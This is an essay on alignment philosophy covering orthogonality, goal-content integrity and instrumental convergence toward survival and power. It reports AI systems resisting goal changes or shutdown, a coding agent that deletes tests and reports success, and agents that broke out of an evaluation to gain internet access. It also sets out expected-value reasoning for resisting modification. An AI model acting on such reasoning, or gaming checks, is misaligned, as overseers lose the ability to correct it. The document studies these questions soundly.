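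Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such a professor, but deny that the professor is making real moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, much as someone might call a film "a classic" to report what critics think of it. Another suggestion is that amoralists are not fully competent with moral words. Dung argues that, on either account, their judgements do not count as moral because they lack the right connection to motivation, not because amoralists lack intelligence.

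Strong internalism does not rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the statement would not be a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

His reply shows that the argument depends on an ambiguity in what it means to know a moral truth:

| What "knowing" requires | Would a superintelligence know moral truths? | Would the knowledge motivate it? |
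|---|---|---|
| Giving correct answers to moral questions | Plausibly, if there are such truths and it can discover them | Not necessarily, since amoralists can do this too |
| Making sincere moral judgements, as strong internalists understand them | Not guaranteed by intelligence alone | Yes, by definition |

The argument works only if both answers are yes on the same row. An internalist could try to get two yeses on the second row by insisting that a mind without sincere moral judgements lacks a concept, and that a true superintelligence would lack none. But if being motivated is part of having the concept, this reply assumes that a superintelligence would have moral motives, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

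Dung's objection is good, but it does not rule out a weaker claim. Moral reflection might tend to change what certain machines want, even if the meaning of "moral judgement" does not guarantee it. Finding out would require evidence about particular kinds of machine.

### What philosophers think of the premises

Moral realism and internalism are both fairly popular among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18 per cent for internalism and 44.80 per cent for externalism.

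PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows internalism slightly ahead of externalism among all 1,429 respondents, by 41.01 to 39.33 per cent. But internalism may be losing support. In a set of departments chosen for comparison with the 2009 survey, it fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent over eleven years, while externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent.

It is tempting to multiply the figures for metaethicists to find out how many accept both premises:

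0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27

This would be correct only if realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists, and Dung notes that they seem less likely. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers 931 philosophers in the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If a similar relation held among metaethicists in 2020, the share who accept both realism and internalism would be nearer 22 per cent. The two percentages alone are consistent with any overlap from about 7 per cent to 41 per cent, the figure if every internalist were a realist.

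None of these numbers is the probability that the argument succeeds, because a philosopher who accepts internalism may accept only the conditional kind, and a majority of philosophers could be wrong. The survey does show that someone who dismisses realism as obviously silly disagrees with most specialists, and that the combination the argument needs is much less popular than realism alone.

Realism and internalism are hard to combine if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Realists normally think that a moral judgement is a belief about a fact. If Hume was right, a person could hold that belief without being motivated to act on it, so a realist who agrees with him has to give up internalism. An internalist who agrees with him has to suspect that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs.

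### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith tried to resolve this conflict in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that believing you have a reason to keep a promise is, roughly, believing that you would want yourself to keep it if you were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to keep the promise is irrational by her own standards. On this account, moral judgements can be beliefs and still motivate rational people, which makes Smith a conditional internalist.

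Moral facts that apply to everyone can exist only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Smith expected that they would, and he took it as some evidence that people who argue carefully about moral questions often come to agree. David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had not given good enough grounds for this expectation. Sobel's doubt seems reasonable, because people who argue about ethics usually have a good deal in common to begin with, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds that begin with different desires. If two people start with very different desires and each removes every inconsistency, they may end up with two different consistent sets.

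Even if Smith was right, his conclusion would apply only to machines that were fully rational in his sense, which requires more than skill at prediction and planning.

### Petersen's ethical paperclip machine

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a different argument that coherence leads to ethics. He accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering in the world. But he argues that coherence would lead to ethical behaviour in a mind with certain beliefs about itself, and that a superintelligence would have those beliefs. He presents this as devil's advocacy, using ideas he thinks Bostrom already accepts.

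The argument starts from the vagueness of an instruction such as "maximise paperclips". The instruction does not specify whether staples count, or whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long, exist only in a computer simulation, or can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

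It is not obvious how a machine could correct its own final goal. If it rejects a goal for falling short of some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it changes its goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He proposes coherence as the standard, since it can guide a choice between goals but is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, and the machine would have to resolve the conflict by considering everything else it believed and wanted.

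An agent's plans also have to be coherent over time. Petersen borrows the character Hortense from a later paper by Street. Like Parfit's man, she is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom's reply to Parfit is that such a person could be irrational without being unintelligent. Petersen thinks this reply assumes too sharp a line between means and ends. Hortense keeps thwarting her own plans, which looks like a failure even in Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence.

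(Street's purpose was to defend the indifference as rational. She also imagined someone whose psychology really did change each Tuesday, so that he felt pain that day but did not mind it. Petersen agrees that this person could be coherent, so coherence does not rule out every strange preference.)

To make coherent plans, an agent must be able to rely on its future selves. A program can copy itself, exchange memories with other programs or redesign its own mind, so it may be unclear which systems are its future selves. There might be no fact about which of the resulting systems was the original. Petersen infers that the machine would see no important difference between a future self and any other successor that carried on its goals. It would also recognise that it was itself a successor of its human designers, so it would look to their goals when working out the details of its own, and conclude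 that they had wanted paperclips somebody could use. Its designers' goals would have no sharp boundary from other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a coherent way to take account of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

The step from successors back to designers is hard to accept. A machine has an obvious reason to cooperate with its successors, since they will carry out its plans. Its designers' wishes are evidence of what they meant it to do, but it needs a further reason to care what they meant. People know that natural selection gave them desires that led their ancestors to have children, and many still choose not to have any. The last step has a similar gap, because Gibbard's Caligula could understand everything Petersen says about copies and successors and still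 take account of other people's goals only to frustrate them.

Petersen acknowledges that his argument has a gap, because engineers could perhaps specify a simple goal completely, such as making as many clips as possible from a certain alloy, to an exact shape and size. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and the argument would not apply. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Four years later, in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still found it unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values, because comparing them seems to require a further standard.

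### Would people like the result?

Even if all these objections fail, and every superintelligence would discover the true morality and follow it, people might still be appalled by what it did. Dung notes that a morally good machine might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, though he adds that in that case we probably ought not to resist. If the right thing is to create as much happiness as possible, for instance, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace human beings with happier creatures that need less space. Under a different moral theory, it might have to leave people alone while they made terrible mistakes.

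Even if the argument is sound, a superintelligence could end up with values that seem alien to us. Many people hope that the true morality would be a kinder and more consistent version of what they already believe, but realism doesn't guarantee that. If Street is right about how natural selection shaped our moral feelings, and realism is still true, the moral truth could be far from anything we find natural. A machine could then have correct values whose point no human could see. And if externalists are right about motivation, people might become convinced that the machine was doing the right thing and still want to stop it.

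## Would an agent that can question its goals change them?

People often change their minds about what they want without deciding whether there are moral truths. Someone who has collected stamps for ten years may look through her albums, wonder why she ever cared, and take up the piano. A machine that could think at least as well as she does might likewise stop caring about its paperclips, whether or not internalists are right.

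Müller and Cannon use an agent's ability to question its goals to attack the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reduce the argument to two premises: "Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control", and "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals", which is a short form of the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would escape human control because it had general intelligence, which covers the full range of human abilities. It could have any goal only if its intelligence were purely instrumental. If they are right, each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but together they do not support the conclusion.

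Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't save the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do whatever people can. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to start thinking about its electricity supply and the people who control it. But a program that can think about those things should also be able to consider whether winning at Go is worth it. Writers on AI risk imagine a Go program that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, but never one that realises some things matter more than winning, a distinction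 Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider any thought a human can, but it would not have to accept every such thought as true. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program judges everything by how many games it wins, and killing all humans would not change that number, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for it. If "negative utility" were instead defined as, say, more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program would agree that killing everyone has negative utility but carry on, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the Commandments.

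Häggström's reply suggests a principled way to distinguish the thoughts a program would use from those it wouldn't. If the program's goal is to win, the thought of being turned off is useful because it changes the program's estimate of its chance of winning. The thought that other things matter more than winning doesn't change that estimate. The charge of equivocation therefore fails against a machine that uses all its knowledge, however broad, to serve one fixed goal, but it is still a fair warning against assuming that every generally intelligent machine would work like this.

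Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a foolish goal: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but unwilling to do so, willing to reflect on them but never to revise them, or willing to revise them but not to act on the result. Häggström rules out the first because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goals sometimes, though he can't say how often, and to revise them only in unusual situations.

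### Why the present goal usually wins

The reason for expecting so little revision is known as *goal-content integrity*, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being changed. It follows from a few assumptions about how the agent chooses:

1. The agent compares its possible actions by how well each would serve its present final goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of its possible actions.
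3. After a change, the agent would put its effort and skill into the new goal, so it would probably achieve less of what it wants now.
4. By the standard in step 1, changing the goal is therefore usually worse than keeping it.

Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to wetlands instead, and predicts these results:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Wetlands saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 10 million | 0 |
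| Switch to saving wetlands | 1 million | 500 |

After switching, the machine would be glad that it had switched. But it has to choose beforehand, when it still counts paperclips, and 10 million is more than 1 million. If U is its present utility function and E stands for expected value, it will switch only if

E[U | switch] > E[U | keep]

The new utility function appears on neither side.

The same reasoning gives the machine a motive to stop people from changing its goal. It does not apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent drops as soon as it finds a better method. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental, in a sense, than survival, because a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

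The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine that makes paperclips could not see, by some deeper standard, that preserving ecosystems is better, and switch goals. Häggström answered, in line with what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma", that the machine's real final goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer protects the argument, but it makes the stability of final goals partly a matter of definition and leaves open whether any real machine would have a final goal in that sense. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity". His answer also assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be false if moral truths could motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent.

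### When the present goal recommends a change

Step 4 says "usually" because an agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by giving it up. Bostrom describes four kinds of case:

- *Social signalling.* An agent may lose deals because nobody trusts it. A paperclip maximiser that wants steel on credit could make keeping its promises a final goal and let the supplier inspect its code.
- *Other agents' preferences.* Somebody else may care what the agent wants, and reward or punish it accordingly.
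- *Goals about its own goals.* An agent may have the final goal of becoming compassionate for its own sake. It would then welcome a change that made it care about others.
- *Storage costs.* Part of a utility function may cost more to keep than it is worth. Suppose that a machine has elaborate preferences about paperclips on planets with two suns, and that the memory they occupy could otherwise help it make 1,000 more clips. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the preferences will ever matter, and they would then be worth a million clips, their expected value is one clip. The machine should delete them.

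Häggström gives an example in which another agent's preferences lead an AI to change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying will result in more paperclips.

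Even this example depends on how the machine makes decisions. Häggström notes that it works under both classical decision theories but apparently fails under functional decision theory, which is newer and controversial. Supporters of that theory designed it partly so that agents could make themselves immune to blackmail, because an agent known to refuse such ultimatums may receive fewer of them.

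These exceptions show that a rational agent can change its final goal, but they give little reason to expect that reflection will make machines wiser. Häggström's captor could equally have demanded that the agent value staples. Only the agent with a goal about its own goals changes because it considers the new goal better, and its designers or its history must already have given it that ideal.

### Totschnig's case for revision

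In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls the derivation the "finality argument" and rejects one of its assumptions, that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He thinks an agent's understanding of the world determines both what its goal means and whether it regards the goal as valid.

Totschnig's point about meaning extends Petersen's argument about what counts as a paperclip. Petersen allowed that an exact specification might avoid the problem, but Totschnig thinks it could not. If the specification gives a size in metres, for example, it relies on a definition that refers to light, a vacuum and the second, which all depend on physical theories that could turn out to be confused. The machine would then have to decide whether to follow the instruction as its writers understood it or as they would have understood it had they known better. Judges face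 a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

This is a good objection to the idea that a goal could have a perfectly fixed meaning, but a weaker reason to expect dramatic changes, since many concepts survive a change of theory well enough for practical purposes. When scientists redefined the metre in 1983, existing tape measures were still accurate enough for carpentry. A separate problem is how far a machine's values might shift without the machine or anyone else intending it.

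Totschnig puts more weight on whether a goal is valid. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle. It would therefore not pursue just any goal that people gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects an AI to change its original goal once it finds values in whichever source is the right one.

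He considers this argument indisputable, but it has a gap. A machine could know that people expect goals to be justified without requiring a justification for its own final goal. If it does care whether its goals serve some higher value, that value is a better candidate for its final goal.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, gives the example of a machine with a hierarchy of goals. Its top goal is to serve humanity, and a lower goal is to make paperclips. When it judges that people have enough paperclips, it starts making something else. Dennis suggests that many people would call this machine fully autonomous, even though its top goal hasn't changed.

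Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superhuman AI are unfounded. This goes further than his stated aim of showing that a general AI "may very well" change its final goal. That possibility makes permanent control uncertain, but to dismiss the paperclip maximiser, he would have to show that every such AI would revise its goal, and in a direction that ruled out paperclips.

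### Would an absurd goal look like a design fault?

Another objection is that a superintelligent machine would know it can make mistakes. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) considers a machine whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness, and which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts have blurred edges, that some of its probabilities are wrong, and that it has to cut searches short for lack of time. When the programmers tell it that the drip is exactly the sort of conclusion a faulty system would reach, it could ignore them only by treating its conclusions as beyond error, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks a machine built on this assumption would notice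 the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

Whether putting people on a dopamine drip is a mistake depends on the machine's goal. If the goal is to make people happy in the sense its programmers had in mind, their horror is strong evidence that the machine has misunderstood, and knowing that it is fallible should make it stop. If training has given it the goal of raising dopamine levels, it may have made no mistake. It can accept that its programmers built it badly by their own standards and still have no reason to do what they meant. Loosemore's argument is therefore strong for machines that are uncertain about their goals or aim to do what people intended, and weak for others.

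Programmers could add code that makes the machine check its plans with them. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's worry that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine that is supposed to ask before acting would have to ask before doing that. This is fair if asking first is a firm rule, but not if it is only one more quantity to maximise.

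In the position paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Loosemore, arguing that developers have to build in the ability to question objectives. In one of Chang's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes the project's tests and reports success. Chang thinks greater skill alone would not make the agent ask whether the instruction was worth carrying out in that form. The argument relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, so it gives that thesis no independent support.

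### Why do people revise their ends?

Anyone who expects machines to keep their goals has to explain why people often change theirs. One explanation is that people do not know exactly what they want. A woman who becomes a barrister for the prestige may realise after five years that she had always wanted to be good at something difficult, and become a cabinetmaker. She has changed her beliefs about her ultimate goals, but perhaps not the goals themselves. Häggström similarly regards the search for the meaning of life as a symptom of confusion. The paperclip maximiser doesn't search because it already knows its goal. He adds that the closest human equivalent to its dedication may be an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

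People also have conflicting goals. Totschnig describes someone who gives up a political cause for her family. He reports that defenders of the finality argument would say neither was ever her final goal, because evolution and society have left her with a jumble of motives that prevail at different times. Totschnig accepts that this is probably true of some people, but thinks others change course because they have revised their view of where value comes from.

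Bostrom's example of becoming a parent is harder to explain as confusion. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. They may already want to care about someone in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the new goal with it.

Dung suggests that people may not revise their most basic ends at all, if these are drives such as those for food and oxygen. Even a hunger striker still gets hungry, so she has overridden the drive without removing it. But this reply uses "final goals" very differently from most people, who would not describe getting oxygen as a stamp collector's goal in life.

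The explanations apply to different kinds of AI:

| Why people revise their ends | An AI that might do so too | An AI that would lack this reason |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know exactly what they want | One that has to infer its goal from instructions, examples or its own behaviour | One that knows its goal precisely |
| Their ends conflict | One that training has left with several competing aims | One with a single consistent utility function |
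| They have ends about what to become | One that wants to be honest, say, and sees that it falls short | One that cares only about things outside itself |
| They change their view of where value comes from | One that wants its goals to have a justification | One that wants its goal achieved regardless |

The paperclip maximiser always belongs in the last column, because Bostrom designed it that way. A machine more intelligent than any human could belong in either column. People seem to reconsider their lives more than other animals do, and Häggström allows that "extrapolating wildly" from this might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. But people also differ from other animals in having language, and friends who ask what they are doing with their lives, so the human habit of revising ends is poor evidence that intelligence alone produces revision. Segerdahl (2022), discussing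 Totschnig on a research-ethics blog, wonders whether it makes sense to project any human self-image onto future AI.

### Agents with no single goal

Loosemore thought the frightening scenarios all assumed a machine that reasons by explicit logic and has its goals written down as statements. He contrasted this machine with a system of many small interacting parts, which settle into a state that satisfies many weak constraints as well as possible. Its motives would be spread through the system rather than contained in any single line of code. He remarked in 2014 that nobody had built a logical machine with general human-level intelligence, whereas about seven billion people were already systems of the other kind.

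Today's language models are closer to the second kind, at least in that nobody writes a final goal into them. The derivation of goal-content integrity is hard to apply to them, because step 1 requires a present goal for comparing the options. An assistant might tend to finish its tasks, tell the truth and please its users. If it could decide whether to become less eager to please, its honesty might lead it to make the change, while its eagerness might lead it to stay as it is. The result would depend on how strong each tendency was, and perhaps on the wording of the question.

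Such a system could revise its goals more readily than a paperclip maximiser, but that doesn't make it safe. Loosemore expected a design that weighs many constraints to avoid fanatical behaviour, but he also thought humans have such a design, and some humans are fanatics. Lacking a final goal doesn't guarantee flexibility either. Dennis describes planning programs that have no final goal and instead pursue a series of limited ones, such as making enough paperclips. As of 2020, researchers had no widely agreed method for enabling these programs to add their own goals.

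A system with conflicting aims might also resolve the conflict over time. If one aim came to dominate, the system would then have a reason to protect it, and goal-content integrity would begin to apply. Häggström, using a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If moral truth motivates every sufficiently intelligent agent, there is only one possible endpoint. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, or the path might never settle. If there are several, developers would have to find out which ones are good for people and start the AI where its goal would move towards one of them. An AI with several evenly matched aims might start at a point where a small difference in training could decide which endpoint it reached.

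## Which subgoals would agents with different final goals share?

An AI would probably have to keep running to pursue its final goal, whatever that goal was. More electricity, more steel and a better understanding of the world would usually help too. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals like these. If it is true, people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

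The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, describing several "basic AI drives", including self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom adopted the underlying idea in 2012 but disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with all sorts of aims file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but one wouldn't normally say that they have a drive to do so.

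### The subgoals on Bostrom's list

Besides goal-content integrity, Bostrom's list contains four subgoals, none of which holds without exception:

- *Survival.* An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there. A machine can therefore have a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own existence.
- *Better cognition.* Clearer thinking generally leads to better decisions, but not every improvement is worth its cost. A clever bookmaker could exploit an agent with inconsistent probabilities, much as anyone could exploit Taylor's fruit trader, but an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker has little reason to make its probabilities consistent.
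- *Better technology.* More efficient methods help with most projects, though what counts as better depends on who is judging. Mechanised looms made cloth more cheaply, and the handloom weavers whose skills became worthless had good reason to oppose them.
- *Resources.* With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy for defences, and for computers to work out how to run the planet better.

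Bostrom expects the last three to matter most to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could gather distant resources with very little effort by sending out probes that copy themselves. An agent that arrived after others had claimed everything might have no reason to expand.

### Familiar means and unfamiliar ends

People can recognise these subgoals because they are useful for human projects too. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller on a distant planet who finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can tell that somebody built it for a purpose, even if she doesn't know whether it makes cars or computers.

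A human observer would understand only the means a paperclip maximiser uses, not its final goal. Most people value survival partly for its own sake, whereas a paperclip maximiser would value itself only as a tool for making paperclips. Once it had used up all the other metal, it would have a reason to turn itself into paperclips.

Shared subgoals can also bring agents into conflict. A machine that builds paperclip factories and one that builds hospitals both need steel, and any steel that one uses is unavailable to the other.

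### A fork with one ending or three

Later writers grouped most of Bostrom's list under the heading of power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that suitably intelligent and strategic agents will by default have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. Sceptics suspected that this idea merely projects human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to show mathematically that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the environment.

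A small example shows how. A machine has to choose between two branches, and it will stay for ever in whichever end state it reaches:

- Left: state A
- Right: a further choice among states B, C and D

Suppose the utilities of the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. Each state is then equally likely to be the best. A machine that always heads for its best state goes left with probability 1/4 and right with probability 3/4.

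Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swapping utilities between states. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Left is best in the 6 where A has the highest utility, and right is best in the other 18, where B, C or D does. Whenever left is best, swapping A's utility with that of B, C or D makes right best. Right is therefore best in most of the arrangements, whatever the four utilities are.

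If A is being switched off and the other states are things the machine could do if it stayed on, most arrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen and loses access to the thousands of outcomes still open to a living player. Most ways of rewarding these outcomes make it best to avoid dying immediately, though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

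They define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. If utilities in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in A averages 1/2, while a machine that can pick the best of B, C and D averages 3/4.

The mathematics depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
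- The agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments.
- In the version that covers shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens on the way to an end state matters. An agent that cared only about its very next state might have no tendency to keep its options open.
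- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. In practice some are more likely than others, because designers usually try to choose a good reward.

The three-in-four figure also requires the states' utilities to be independent. If B, C and D differed only in the colour of a lamp, and that colour did not affect the machine's utility, its best state would be on the right only half the time.

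*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that one can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. The method still counts possible parameter settings, so it can't show which ones training would produce.

### Having power and pursuing it

Bostrom defines a convergent subgoal as one that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. For example, a billion dollars would help him achieve various ends, but trying to get it would take too much time and would probably fail.

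*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar distinction and adds that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. It argues that supporting a prediction of catastrophe would require showing that AI systems would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

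One reply is that a superintelligence could get power with much smaller drawbacks than a person could. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about its desires. This is fair for a drawback such as distaste for violence, but less convincing for time and the risk of failure, since a more capable machine would probably work faster and fail less often whatever it wanted.

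Gallow then tests the thesis with a different model. The agent's desires are still random, but they concern complete ways the world might go, including what the agent does. It might therefore dislike seizing a power station, however useful the station would be. If the agent faces a single choice between two acts, such as seizing the station and dancing the Macarena, with no further choices to follow, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

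Three biases remain. One is towards the agent keeping its present desires, which gives some support to goal-content integrity. Another is towards acts that leave less to chance, which Gallow derives by assuming that desires follow a bell curve. An act with many possible results tends to get a middling score, because good and bad results average out. An act with one certain result is more likely to score very high or very low, so it is more likely to be the agent's best option.

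The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later, so the small example still holds. If the utilities again come from one distribution, Gallow's agent compares A with the best of B, C and D, and usually goes right to choose among those three. Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because the safe option closes off later choices, as dying does in Pac-Man, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop.

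Gallow also warns that "more likely" need not mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that learning about the dangers will take careful empirical work on what AI systems want. (Some evidence about their conduct has since appeared. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate agents that broke out of an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, said they had worked hard to get better internet access, often on the grounds that it might be generally helpful.)

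### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of convergence. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals, but he does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He assigns utilities only to final outcomes, whereas Turner and colleagues assume that the agent collects rewards over time. In his model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes.

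If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the option widens the range of outcomes the agent can bring about in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might, the agent is practically certain to take it. Survival usually adds options in this way, because a surviving agent can do nothing, which leads to the same outcome as being destroyed, or it can act. Free information also adds options, because an agent can always ignore it.

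Tarsney's argument about survival treats a world where the agent does nothing as equivalent to one where it no longer exists. Gallow's agent might care about the difference, which is largely why the two philosophers reach different conclusions. Gallow's model is better at avoiding hidden assumptions about what an agent could want, but Tarsney's seems closer to a machine like the paperclip maximiser, which cares about what it produces and very little about how it does so.

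Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results show more than this, because an agent would accept some risk to get a wider range in every direction.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and here Tarsney proves a negative result. No measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Two kinds of agent would value these options as follows:

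| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants help achieving it. We can't tell which of these gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

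Convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent would do when the agent could gain *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would be tempted unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to try. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would do in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power. He doesn't claim that real AIs would have random goals, and allows that their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

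### Would capable agents cooperate?

An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not give way, they have to compete for power at least partly, but even then they may do better by bargaining than by fighting.

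Suppose that a paperclip machine and a staple machine both want the same 100 tonnes of steel. They can agree on a division or fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed:

| Chance that the paperclip machine wins | Steel destroyed | Its expected steel from fighting | Most that the staple machine could get by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 tonnes | 0.5 × 60 = 30 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
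| 95% | 10 tonnes | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 tonnes | 14.5 tonnes |
| 100% | None | 100 tonnes | None |

In the first case, an equal split gives each machine 50 tonnes instead of an expected 30, so both benefit even if neither cares about the other's goal.

A bargain is of little use if either side can break it without consequences, so capable agents might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might do so to get steel on credit. If there were thousands of such agents, negotiating every conflict separately would be slow, so they might agree on common rules about property and inspection. People would recognise these arrangements as contracts and laws, even if the agents used them to divide up material for paperclips and staples.

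In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may well be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", which might consist of advanced civilisations beyond Earth. He thinks people may have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that follows those norms, and that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable and unwise.

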